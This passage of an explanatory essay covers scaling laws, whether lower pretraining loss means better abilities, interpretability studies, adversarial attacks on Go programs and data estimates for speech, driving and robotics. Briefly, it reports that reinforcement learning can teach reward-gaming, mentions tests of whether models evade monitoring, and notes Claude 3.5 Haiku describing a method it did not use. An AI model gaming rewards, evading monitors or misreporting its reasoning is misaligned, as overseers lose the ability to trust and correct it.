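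Small models need this search because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The chance that four random combinations all fall outside that range is therefore 72% for the small model but only 27% for the larger one. With 64 combinations, it falls to about 0.5% for the small model. If only some of the model sizes in a fit have good settings, the fitted curve partly reflects luck.

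The search is practical because the models are small. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, training one model with 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as training 65,536 models with 4 million parameters each.

Even with careful tuning, however, long extrapolations are not safe. Lourie and colleagues fitted separate laws to independent samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The laws agreed near the measured sizes, but their floors varied widely, and the predicted data requirement depends heavily on the floor. When they compared two transformer designs, the design predicted to do better at very large scale depended on whether they assumed that both had the same floor. They therefore recommend comparing designs near the measured sizes instead of by their extrapolated losses. They used the same source of text throughout and expect experiments on the choice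 of data to need other methods.

Another way to improve forecasts is to change the formula. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of the Chinchilla and OpenAI formulas by raising the whole reducible loss to a power γ:

*L* = *E* + (*A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*)^γ.

If γ is 1, this is the Chinchilla formula, in which extra data reduce the loss by the same amount for every model size. If γ is below 1, extra data help a small model less than a large one, which is plausible because a small model has less capacity to learn from the data.

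On one published collection of runs, the new formula predicted the most distant results only slightly better than Chinchilla's when both were fitted to the full set of runs, with an error of 2.3 compared with 2.5. When both were fitted to a more limited, L-shaped selection of runs, the new formula's error was 1.6 and Chinchilla's was 9.8. But when *Skaling* added the same modification to both formulas and fitted them to the full set, Chinchilla's predicted the most distant results better, with an error of 0.8 compared with 1.6, even though the new formula still fitted the runs more closely.

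## Whether a lower loss means a good solution

A developer who could perfectly forecast a language model's loss would still not know what the model could do. The loss measures how well the model predicts the next token, but most people use models for *downstream tasks*, such as answering questions correctly or writing working programs and proofs.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models and described the abilities that came with them. OpenAI measured the loss per token, also called log-perplexity, on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training.

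| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | solving open mathematical problems |
| Models still to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | unknown |

The probabilities are calculated from the losses, assuming natural logarithms. Those for GPT-4 and for a model that solved problems no mathematician had solved differ by only seven percentage points. Pachocki stresses that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

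The floor is also unknown, so the figures can't show how close these models are to the best possible predictor. If the floor for this code is 0.6, the reducible loss fell by about half, from 0.31 for GPT-4 to 0.16 for the later model. If the floor is 0.7, it fell by more than two thirds, from 0.21 to 0.06. Pachocki expects smaller drops in loss to bring larger gains in ability as models approach the floor. If so, a flattening loss curve would be weak evidence that progress was ending.

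The loss has also been falling faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take over three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, so the faster fall doesn't show what more data alone achieves.

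### How a smooth loss can hide a sudden ability

The loss is an average over all tokens, and an ability may depend on very few of them. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the result of a calculation, and the probability a model gives the correct result rises from 1% to 90%. The loss on those tokens falls from 4.6 to 0.1, but the average loss falls by only 0.00045. Changing only the random starting values of a training run can change the average loss by far more than that.

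When a task has many steps, steady improvement on single steps looks like a sudden jump in the success rate for the whole task. If a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in 0.6% of attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds in 37%, and at 99.9% in 90%.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many reported jumps in ability come from scoring that gives no credit for nearly correct answers. When they gave partial credit, several of the jumps turned into smooth curves. Forecasters can measure the smooth quantity in small models and use it to predict how larger ones will perform. But someone who needs a correct answer gets no benefit from a nearly correct one, so for them the jump in usefulness is real.

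OpenAI used a smooth quantity of this kind to predict how well GPT-4 would write short Python programs. Across a set of problems, the average logarithm of the pass rate followed a power law,

−average(log pass rate) = α × *C*^(−*k*),

where *C* is the computation used in training and α and *k* are fitted constants. Models trained with up to 1,000 times less computation were enough to predict GPT-4's pass rate on a subset of the problems. The regularity belonged to the average, and on a single problem a larger model could do worse than a smaller one.

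### How often a single task is predictable

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, asked how common such regularity is. They took results on 46 standard tasks from an earlier study, Gadre and colleagues' *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024). The usual hypothesis is that performance *y* depends on the loss *x* by a formula such as

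*y* = *a* × e^(*cx*) + *b*,

so that plotting *y* against e^(*cx*) gives a straight line, which a developer can extend. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, fitted this pattern closely. In the other 28, performance got worse as the loss fell, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend or rose abruptly after a flat stretch.

The earlier study, whose title suggests the opposite conclusion, forecast the average error over a selection of tasks, and irregularities in single tasks can cancel out in an average. The loss is therefore a more reliable guide for a developer who wants a generally better model than for one who needs a particular skill.

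The text used to measure the loss matters too. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a more mixed collection. One task was HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short description. When the loss was measured on C4 text, both groups of models had the same relation between loss and HellaSwag score. When it was measured on program code, the C4 models seemed much better at HellaSwag for any given loss. This is probably because RedPajama contains code, which lowers a model's loss on code without helping it complete everyday descriptions. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, changing the text used to measure the loss reversed which training collection looked better.

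Two studies can find different trends even when they use the same training text and task. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, and three of them showed a different trend. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, which gave the models a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, appeared to have no trend in the second study only because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

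The BoolQ case is a reason not to treat 39% as a fixed share of all tasks. The models in the earlier study had at most 7 billion parameters, and a task that is still too hard for every model tested will look trendless or noisy. Lourie and colleagues describe the unreliability as a feature of current practice that better measurement methods might overcome.

Later work found more regularity. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted accuracy directly from the training budget, without predicting the loss first. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens. With a fixed number of tokens per parameter, the negative logarithm of accuracy on several popular tasks followed a simple power law. For example, if some increase in computation halves that logarithm,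 accuracy might rise from 25% to 50%, and two further increases by the same factor would raise it to 71% and then 84%.

The direct method extrapolated better than forecasting the loss and then converting it into accuracy, because the errors of the two steps compound. So part of the irregularity came from the prediction method. But the finding covers well-known benchmarks on which the smaller models already made progress. It can't be used to predict abilities that none of the measured models has, such as those Pachocki expects at 0.68.

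### What the loss leaves out

OpenAI's figures describe models at the end of *pretraining*, the stage in which they learn to predict text. Developers then usually apply *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This can add a great deal of ability that the pretraining loss doesn't measure.

Anthropic's chief science officer made this the main objection in a reply to Pachocki. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls the loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and compared losses with scores on the company's version of an index that, as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains, merges many benchmarks into a single scale. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gave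 these figures from the comparison:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although their losses are practically the same. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models show the same effect on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

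GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but only the third-highest score. OpenAI trained it with far more pretraining computation than GPT-4o, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that many people found it disappointing. GPT-4.5 still scored ten points higher than GPT-4o, which had a higher loss. Neither model had the extensive reinforcement learning for reasoning that went into o1 and o3. Loss and reinforcement learning both contribute to the score, so loss is a better guide when models have had similar training after pretraining.

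The dispute matters in practice because Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss and not cross them until they can monitor their models better. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable. Kaplan also warned, according to IT之家, that developers could manipulate the measure once it became a target, and might rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to get rewards in unwanted ways. He prefers to combine benchmarks of finished models with direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring.

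Pachocki's own list of weaknesses already included the omission of later training and the difficulty of comparing companies, which use different text and *tokenizers*, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose a model's total loss on a file is 900. If the tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens, the loss per token is 0.90. If another tokenizer splits it into 900 tokens, the loss per token is 1.00, although the model has predicted the file equally well.

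The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports a concern that this may affect OpenAI's series, because the company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer produces fewer tokens and OpenAI didn't correct for this, the figures understate the progress at that point and exaggerate the later acceleration. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test text.

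Microsoft avoided the problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text with the same tokenizer. The result was 0.819, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For companies with different tokenizers, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests dividing the loss by the length of the text in bytes, which is the same for every tokenizer.

Mowshowitz also questions how much of the mathematical ability came from the lower loss. In the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed, yet the models improved greatly. When the loss did drop, many other things were improving too, and a correlation across a dozen models from one company can't separate their effects from the effect of the lower loss. OpenAI could test for a causal role more directly by giving an older and a newer base model identical later training and comparing the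 results.

### Many partial rules instead of one algorithm

Two models with the same loss may also have learned different kinds of solution. Gwern suggested that a network with too many sums to memorise would eventually find a procedure for adding. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked inside language models and found neither a table of memorised answers nor a procedure.

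The researchers studied four models, mainly the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, on short arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68. To find which components affected the answer, they replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem and checked whether the answer changed. Most of the computation took place in a small set of neurons, about 200 in each of the relevant layers. They then recorded which pairs of numbers activated each neuron.

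The typical neuron implemented a rough rule. One might respond when the result lies between 150 and 180 and raise the probability of every answer in that range. Another might respond when the result ends in 8. No single rule gives the answer, but both of these raise the probability of 158, while most other numbers get a boost from one or neither. Nikankin and colleagues classified about nine in ten of the important neurons as implementing such rules. Disabling the neurons whose rules applied to a sum damaged the answer much more than disabling other important neurons.

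Saved copies of another model, Pythia, from different points in its training show that the rules appeared early and became more numerous and accurate. A general procedure never replaced them, so additional training only improved the existing kind of solution.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar in a more capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced how it adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the sum while another works out that the last digit must be 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

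However, gradient descent can find a general algorithm. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, so that sums wrap around to 0 after 112. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions and first memorised those. Much later it began to answer the rest correctly, because it had learned to treat each number as an angle and combine the angles using trigonometric identities. Adding two angles gives the angle for the sum, and angles wrap around after a full circle just as the sums do after 112. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, helped because the general method needs smaller weights than the memorised table.

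A collection of partial rules can still be a good solution by the definition used so far, because rules that get 99.9% of ordinary sums right have a low error on those sums. But they can fail when the inputs change. Unlike a procedure for adding, which works for numbers of any length, rules about results between 150 and 180 don't help to add two 40-digit numbers.

These studies also concern answers that a model gives immediately. Current models usually write out intermediate steps or run a program first. Rough rules then only have to be right for one digit or line at a time, and the written procedure provides the generality that the network's internal method lacks.

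### Accurate predictions without a coherent map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether a model that predicts routes also learns the street map. They represented each journey through Manhattan as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns, and trained transformers to predict the next turn. A model trained on the shortest routes proposed legal turns almost every time.

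The researchers then reconstructed the map that the model's turns implied. It contained streets that don't exist, some of them passing over other streets. The researchers also occasionally replaced the model's chosen turn with another legal one, forcing a detour. When they did this at only 1% of turns, the share of valid routes fell from almost 100% to about two thirds, whereas a driver with a correct map would have found another way.

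Models trained on random routes handled detours much better than those trained on shortest routes. Random routes go everywhere, including the places where a lost driver ends up, which shortest routes rarely pass through. The variety of the data therefore mattered, but a developer who checked only next-turn accuracy would have missed the difference, because all the models did well on it.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' future positions very accurately. To find out whether it had learned gravity, they trained it a little further to output the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its outputs. The formula was not Newton's law, in which force falls with the square of the distance, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another.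 The model seemed to have learned separate rules of thumb that worked for the orbits it had seen.

Both experiments used transformers trained from scratch on a single kind of record. A 2026 language model has been trained on many documents that describe Newton's law, and it can write a program that applies the law. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about what current systems can do in mechanics or navigation. They are better evidence about whether low loss implies understanding, because the experimenters knew the true map and the true law and could check the models against them, which nobody can do with ordinary text.

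### Go programs that lose to simple tricks

The clearest case of a system with strong average performance and a severe weakness comes from the board game Go. KataGo, an open-source program, became far stronger than any human professional by playing tens of millions of games against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. That program was weak enough for amateurs to beat, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

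Its best method was to get KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then slowly surround the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones, a mistake that a moderately good human would avoid. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, copied the method and won 14 of 15 games in early 2023 without a computer's help during play.

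Strong players almost never build such rings, so they were very rare in the games from which KataGo learned. If the position comes up once in a million games and the program always loses it, its winning rate falls by 0.0001 percentage points. Training reduces average error, and fixing this weakness would barely change that average. But an opponent who sets up the position on purpose beats the program nearly every time.

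KataGo's developers tried to fix the problem by adding the missing examples. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the improved program, a version hardened through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a program with a different type of network. Some of these resisted the old attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Each round of new data had corrected play in the known positions without teaching the programs to judge in general when a ring of stones is safe.

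This is a change of distribution, so it doesn't contradict any convergence theorem. It matters most where someone has a motive to look for weak points, as spammers do. A provider whose filter misclassifies 1.2% of ordinary mail can't conclude that it will misclassify the same share of mail designed to get past it. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, small networks forget rare tasks, which is a milder version of the same problem because it happens without an opponent.

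### Proofs that a computer has checked

None of this is evidence that models trained on prediction only imitate the surface of their data. OpenAI gave its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and Pachocki writes that the model with a loss of about 0.76 began to resolve them one after another. A language model also wrote the proofs behind LeanPlan, the 2026 planning system, and a computer checked every step.

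A memorised table cannot contain a proof that nobody had found, and a proof with one invalid step fails the check. These models therefore use some mixture of partial rules and general methods that is enough for exact reasoning about new problems. It is harder to say how much of this ability came from text, because developers also train such models with reinforcement learning.

Average error also matters unusually little in mathematics, because a checker can discard the failed attempts. If a model finds a valid proof in only 1% of attempts, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one of 500 independent attempts is valid, and Lean can identify it. A model can therefore settle a famous problem even if most of its attempts are wrong. A Go program in a match has no such checker and gets one attempt at each move. The email provider has no checker either, so every message that its filter misplaces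 counts as an error.

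## Estimates of the data needed for particular skills

Several researchers and companies have estimated how much data a skill such as transcribing speech or driving a car requires. Some of these estimates are old enough to compare with the amount of data later systems used. The comparison is rarely exact, because the later systems usually worked differently and were evaluated on different tests.

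### Speech recognition

In 2003, speech recognizers made about ten times as many mistakes as people, and researchers were calling for training sets to grow from 50 to 500 to 5,000 hours. In *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems and Human Listeners*, Moore (2003) asked how many hours a recognizer would need to match a person.

Moore started from published results for speech recognizers on broadcast news. One recognizer got 33.3% of words wrong after training on 1 hour of transcribed speech, 20.7% after 33 hours and 18.0% after 123 hours. Error rates like these fall close to a straight line when plotted against training hours on a logarithmic scale. Moore extrapolated several of these lines and found that they approached zero error at between 600,000 and 10 million hours of training speech.

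He compared this with the speech that people hear. A baby hears about 20 minutes of speech addressed to it a day, or 120 hours in the first year. By his rough estimates, a ten-year-old has heard 10,000 hours and an 80-year-old 150,000. The recognizers would therefore need between 4 and 70 lifetimes of speech. Trained on a ten-year-old's 10,000 hours, they would still get 10% to 20% of words wrong. Moore concluded that the field needed methods that would make the line steeper, and he did not recommend collecting that much speech.

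Thirteen years later, *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported that a Microsoft system had matched professional transcribers on recorded telephone calls. To measure human performance, the researchers added the test recordings to the weekly workload of a commercial transcription service without telling the transcribers. On Switchboard, a set of calls between strangers, the professionals got 5.9% of words wrong and the system 5.8%. On CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives, the figures were 11.3% and 11.0%. The system had learned from about 2,000 hours of speech, roughly what a three-year-old has heard by Moore's estimate.

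Moore's estimate was too high partly because he extended his lines to an error rate of zero, although people make mistakes too. Extending the same lines only to 5.9% gives between about 45,000 and 420,000 hours, which is still 20 to 200 times what Microsoft used.

The estimate also depends on which points are chosen. A line through the results at 1 and 123 hours reaches zero error at 35,000 hours, while a line through those at 33 and 123 hours, where the error was falling more slowly, reaches it at about 800,000.

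But the largest part of the miss probably comes from better methods. After 300 hours of speech, one of Microsoft's networks already had an error of 7.7% on Switchboard, while Moore's lines are still at 16% or more. Nearly seven times as much speech, 2,000 hours, lowered the network's error only to 6.6%. News broadcasts and telephone calls are different tasks, but spontaneous calls are generally harder, so the comparison with Moore's lines probably understates the gain from better methods. The final 5.8% came from combining several networks.

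The meaning of "human level" is also unclear. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work in which very careful transcribers disagreed on 4.1% to 4.5% of words and quick ones on 9.6%. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) made a new measurement of human performance and concluded that parity was attainable on Switchboard but not yet achieved, and "a distant dream" for CallHome. It notes that nearly all the training calls were between strangers, so CallHome comes from a different distribution. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) adds that conversational speech has no objectively correct transcript, because people also produced the transcripts used for scoring.

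### Language, translation and images

In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019), Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos used the learning curves that Baidu had measured two years earlier to estimate how much data was needed to reach target errors. They collected the targets from experts and earlier studies, and assumed that error falls as a pure power law as the amount of data grows.

| Task | Best error in 2019 | Target | Increase in data | Projected data |
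|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word (loss) | 3.37 | 2.48 | 100 times | 77 billion words |
| Predicting the next character (bits) | 1.30 | 0.70 | 971 times | 3.4 trillion characters |
| Translation (share of tokens wrong) | 28% | 12% | 750 times | 97 billion tokens |
| Speech (share of characters wrong) | 9.5% | 4% | 33 times | 14 billion characters |
| Photographs (first guess wrong) | 19.4% | 5% | 81 times | 103 million images |

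The first two rows describe nearly the same target. The text averaged about five characters per word, so a loss of 2.48 per word equals about 0.70 bits per character. Yet the first row's 77 billion words are only about 400 billion characters, roughly a ninth of the 3.4 trillion in the second row. The character network started from a much worse error, so it had to improve more to reach the target. The projections therefore depend on the learner as well as the task.

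Developers soon used more data than the first projection called for. By 2020, GPT-3 had learned from about 300 billion tokens, or 225 billion words. Chinchilla learned from about a trillion words, 14 times the projected amount, but its fitted loss of 1.94 per token, or about 2.6 per word, is still slightly above the target. If a token averages four characters, the same loss is about 0.70 bits per character, which matches the second target. Chinchilla's text had about 5.6 trillion characters, less than twice the projected 3.4 trillion. These conversions are rough, and Chinchilla's text was different, but the second projection was good.

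The word projection was probably too low because the formula lets error keep falling toward zero. Hestness and colleagues chose language targets close to Claude Shannon's 1951 estimates of how predictable English can be, and a real curve should flatten near those estimates. If error cannot fall below 2.3 per word, and the curve starts out as steep as they assumed, reaching 2.48 takes about 5,300 times as much data instead of 100 times. If the limit is 2.48, no amount of data is enough to reach it.

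They also assumed recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time. On a single chip, one pass through the projected data would have taken 84 years for the word network and about 9,600 years for the character network. Developers avoided much of this delay by using many more chips and switching to transformers, which process all the words of a training passage at once.

The speech projection agrees better with Moore's projection than with actual results. At 120 words a minute, 14 billion characters are about 320,000 hours of speech, which is within the range that Moore's lines give for human-level error. Microsoft had reported human-level results with 2,000 hours three years earlier, though it used a combination of networks and different recordings. The amount projected for photographs was modest even then. Hestness and colleagues note that Google had already trained classifiers on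 300 times as many images as earlier data sets contained.

### Learning to drive

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that safe driving without supervision needs roughly 10 billion miles of training data, according to Carscoops. His earlier figure was 6 billion, according to Electrek. Tesla's customers passed 10 billion miles with the company's driving system in May 2026. By late November the total was 18 billion, including 7.2 billion in cities, according to Amar Ujala's *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग*.

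Owners still have to supervise the system. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that in October Tesla was aiming to let customers' cars drive unsupervised in the second quarter of 2027, and only inside the zones where its robotaxis operate. In December, Musk said Tesla was very close to letting owners sleep during the trip, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Assisted Driving gets partial approval in China, but it's still hands-on* (2026).

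The data have taught the system something. Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, reported in July that some of Tesla's robotaxis drive without supervision in a few places. By December, Tesla put its robotaxis' total at 10 million autonomous miles, although Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that this may include supervised miles.

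Musk's estimate is hard to test because it doesn't specify what accident rate would count as safe. The mileage counter is also a poor measure of training data because it includes every mile that customers drove with the system on, even with old versions of the software. A network may also learn less from a thousand miles of empty motorway than from one difficult junction. Waymo had driven only 10 million real miles by 2019, plus 10 billion in simulation, according to the newsletter Construction Physics.

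In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo measured how a driving model improves with scale. They used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers, a total of 5.6 million miles, and trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. Each model received 5 seconds of traffic and predicted the movements of up to eight road users over the next 11 seconds.

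The loss fell roughly as a power law in the computation used for training. For each tenfold increase in computation, the best model had about 4.3 times as many parameters and was trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. With the same computation, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, which leaves more computation for processing examples. One explanation the researchers suggest is that uncommon driving situations take a lot of data to capture.

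They then adapted the models to drive a car through simulated 30-second scenarios. The car failed a scenario if it caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures also became less frequent with more computation. This is useful evidence because a model that predicts recorded traffic well can still drive badly once its own decisions change the situation.

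Both curves flattened slightly, and formulas with a constant term fitted the loss better than a pure power law. The constant could be a true lower limit on the loss. But Baniodeh and colleagues list other possible causes, including repeated passes over the data, overlapping examples and information that the model never received from the car's sensors. If missing information is the cause, more miles with the same inputs would not help. The study gives no estimate of how many miles of data a safe driver would need, and its measure of failure includes harmless differences in driving style.

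*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an even earlier plateau. In its simulator, models that learned by imitating drivers had nearly stopped improving after about 20,000 scenes, whereas Waymo's researchers used almost 60 million recorded segments. The amount of data at which improvement levels off is therefore a poor guide to driving in general unless the model, inputs and test are the same.

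### Proving that a car is safe

The number of miles needed to demonstrate safety is a separate question, and it has a much more reliable answer. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, published calculations for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If *p* is the death rate per mile, a car that is exactly as dangerous as a human driver completes *n* miles without a death with probability

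(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*pn*).

If a fleet averages *p* deaths per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains that a fleet must therefore drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

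Showing a modest improvement takes more driving. A count of deaths varies by chance by roughly its own square root, so showing that the cars' death rate is 20% below that of human drivers takes about 5 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale, because some comparisons needed hundreds of billions of miles.

Waymo has now driven about as many miles as the smallest estimate requires. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* reported that the company's driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, which was still too few to assess deadly crashes separately. This agrees with the RAND calculation. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, and a fleet no safer than they are would still have about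 a 5% chance of having none.

Measuring the rate of a more common event takes fewer miles. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 95%. This implies that about 58 were expected and 3 happened. The difference is far too large to be chance, although it depends on how accurately the company estimated the human rate.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, independently compared about 50 million of Waymo's miles with human driving. It found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer crashes with injuries, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. In Austin, their overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

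Waymo collected most of this evidence while already carrying passengers, so the RAND conclusion about testing before release still stands. The calculation also assumes that the driving software stays the same. After an update, the old miles count as evidence only if the new version is at least as safe.

### Robots

Robots that handle objects have no collection of recordings comparable to internet text. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that 300 trillion tokens of good text are available, according to Construction Physics, while the largest current models learn from tens of trillions. For robots, Construction Physics says that where to get the data and how much is needed are both unsolved problems.

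A rough conversion to hours shows how large the gap between text and robot data could be. Reading aloud the 15 trillion tokens reported for Llama 3 would take about 180,000 years at 120 words a minute. If 10,000 people each operated a robot for 2,000 hours a year, they would need 78 years to record as many hours. This doesn't estimate how much data robots need, because an hour of camera images and joint movements contains far more raw information than an hour of reading, though much of it is repetitive.

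The most direct way to collect recordings is *teleoperation*, in which a person moves the robot through a task by remote control. The recordings match what the robot can physically do, but each hour occupies a robot and a person, and only a fraction of the recordings are good enough for training. Robots at work could record themselves more cheaply, and the company Physical Intelligence is trying this in a chocolate factory. But few robots do such work yet, and those that do mostly repeat the same movements under the same conditions.

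Simulation can supply far more data. OpenAI taught a robotic hand to solve a Rubik's Cube with the equivalent of 13,000 years of simulated practice, randomly varying properties such as friction so that the hand would also work in the real world. Simulators model walking fairly accurately, but they are much worse at modeling soft objects such as clothes. Beyond some point, more simulated practice at folding shirts would improve a robot's folding only in simulation.

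Data is easier to collect for cars than for other robots, because people already drive cars and sensors can record the traffic around them. Baniodeh and colleagues also studied whether a model can learn to drive from the recorded behaviour of other road users, partly because they thought this could address the shortage of robot data.

### Brain signals

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers have to record every participant in person, so they need to know whether to recruit more people or record each one for longer. Mauricio, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for EEG Decoding*, trained five kinds of network on four data sets. Two are for judging whether a recording is normal, one is for identifying sleep stages, and one is for identifying movements that volunteers imagined making.

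They fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula with one term for the number of participants and another for the amount of recording per participant. They fitted it using 10%, 25% and 50% of the available participants and tested it on 75% and 100%. In 17 of the 20 combinations of network and data set, the typical error in the predicted loss was below 0.1. The largest error, 0.30, was for a network that did not visibly improve with more sleep data.

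The forecast succeeded, but the number of participants only doubled beyond the fitted range. The constants would be unreliable for longer forecasts, because the exponents for participants range from 0.07 to 1.99 and the floor is zero in 11 of the 20 fits. A floor of zero would mean that enough data could remove all uncertainty about a brain recording.

For example, the network CTNet has an exponent of 0.67 on one of the two data sets of normal and abnormal recordings and 0.07 on the other, even though the task is nearly the same. To halve the part of its loss that depends on the number of participants, CTNet would need 2.8 times as many people on the first data set and 20,000 times as many on the second. Another network, REVE, has an exponent of 0.32 on the second data set and would need about 9 times as many people.

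Mauricio and colleagues base their practical advice more on the measurements than on the fitted curves. Once there were enough participants, longer recordings added little, so they recommend recruiting more people. They suggest recording each person for about 2 minutes of imagined movement, one night of sleep, or 4 minutes for detecting abnormal activity. In one data set, however, each person had only 2.4 minutes of usable recording, so an apparent limit there may just reflect the short recordings.

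### How the estimates fared

| Case | Estimate | Outcome | Main reason for any miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech (Moore) | 600,000 to 10 million hours for almost no errors | 2,000 hours matched transcribers on one test | changed method, and a target of zero |
| Next word (Hestness and colleagues) | 77 billion words | about a trillion words came close | no floor in the curve |
| Next character (Hestness and colleagues) | 3.4 trillion characters | about 5.6 trillion roughly met the target | small miss |
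| Unsupervised driving (Musk) | 6 billion miles, then 10 billion | owners still supervise after 18 billion | no defined target, and miles are a poor unit |
| Proof of safety (Kalra and Paddock) | 275 million miles without a death | 271 million miles are still too few to judge deaths | no miss so far |
| Brain signals (Mauricio and colleagues) | loss with up to twice as many participants | error below 0.1 in 17 of 20 cases | unstable exponents |

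The clearest recurring problem with these estimates is that methods and targets change. Moore's figure was too high because researchers found better recognizers long before anyone had collected a million hours, and because matching a person does not require perfection. Transformers likewise replaced the recurrent networks used in the 2019 projections.

A wrong exponent or a missing floor is harder to detect from later results, because hardly anyone keeps using the old method long enough to test its curve. Moore's extrapolation could have been right about a 2003 recognizer, but nobody trained one on ten million hours to check. The RAND estimate has held up better because it depends on the probability of rare events, not on how any particular system learns.

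## Data requirements in forecasts of advanced AI

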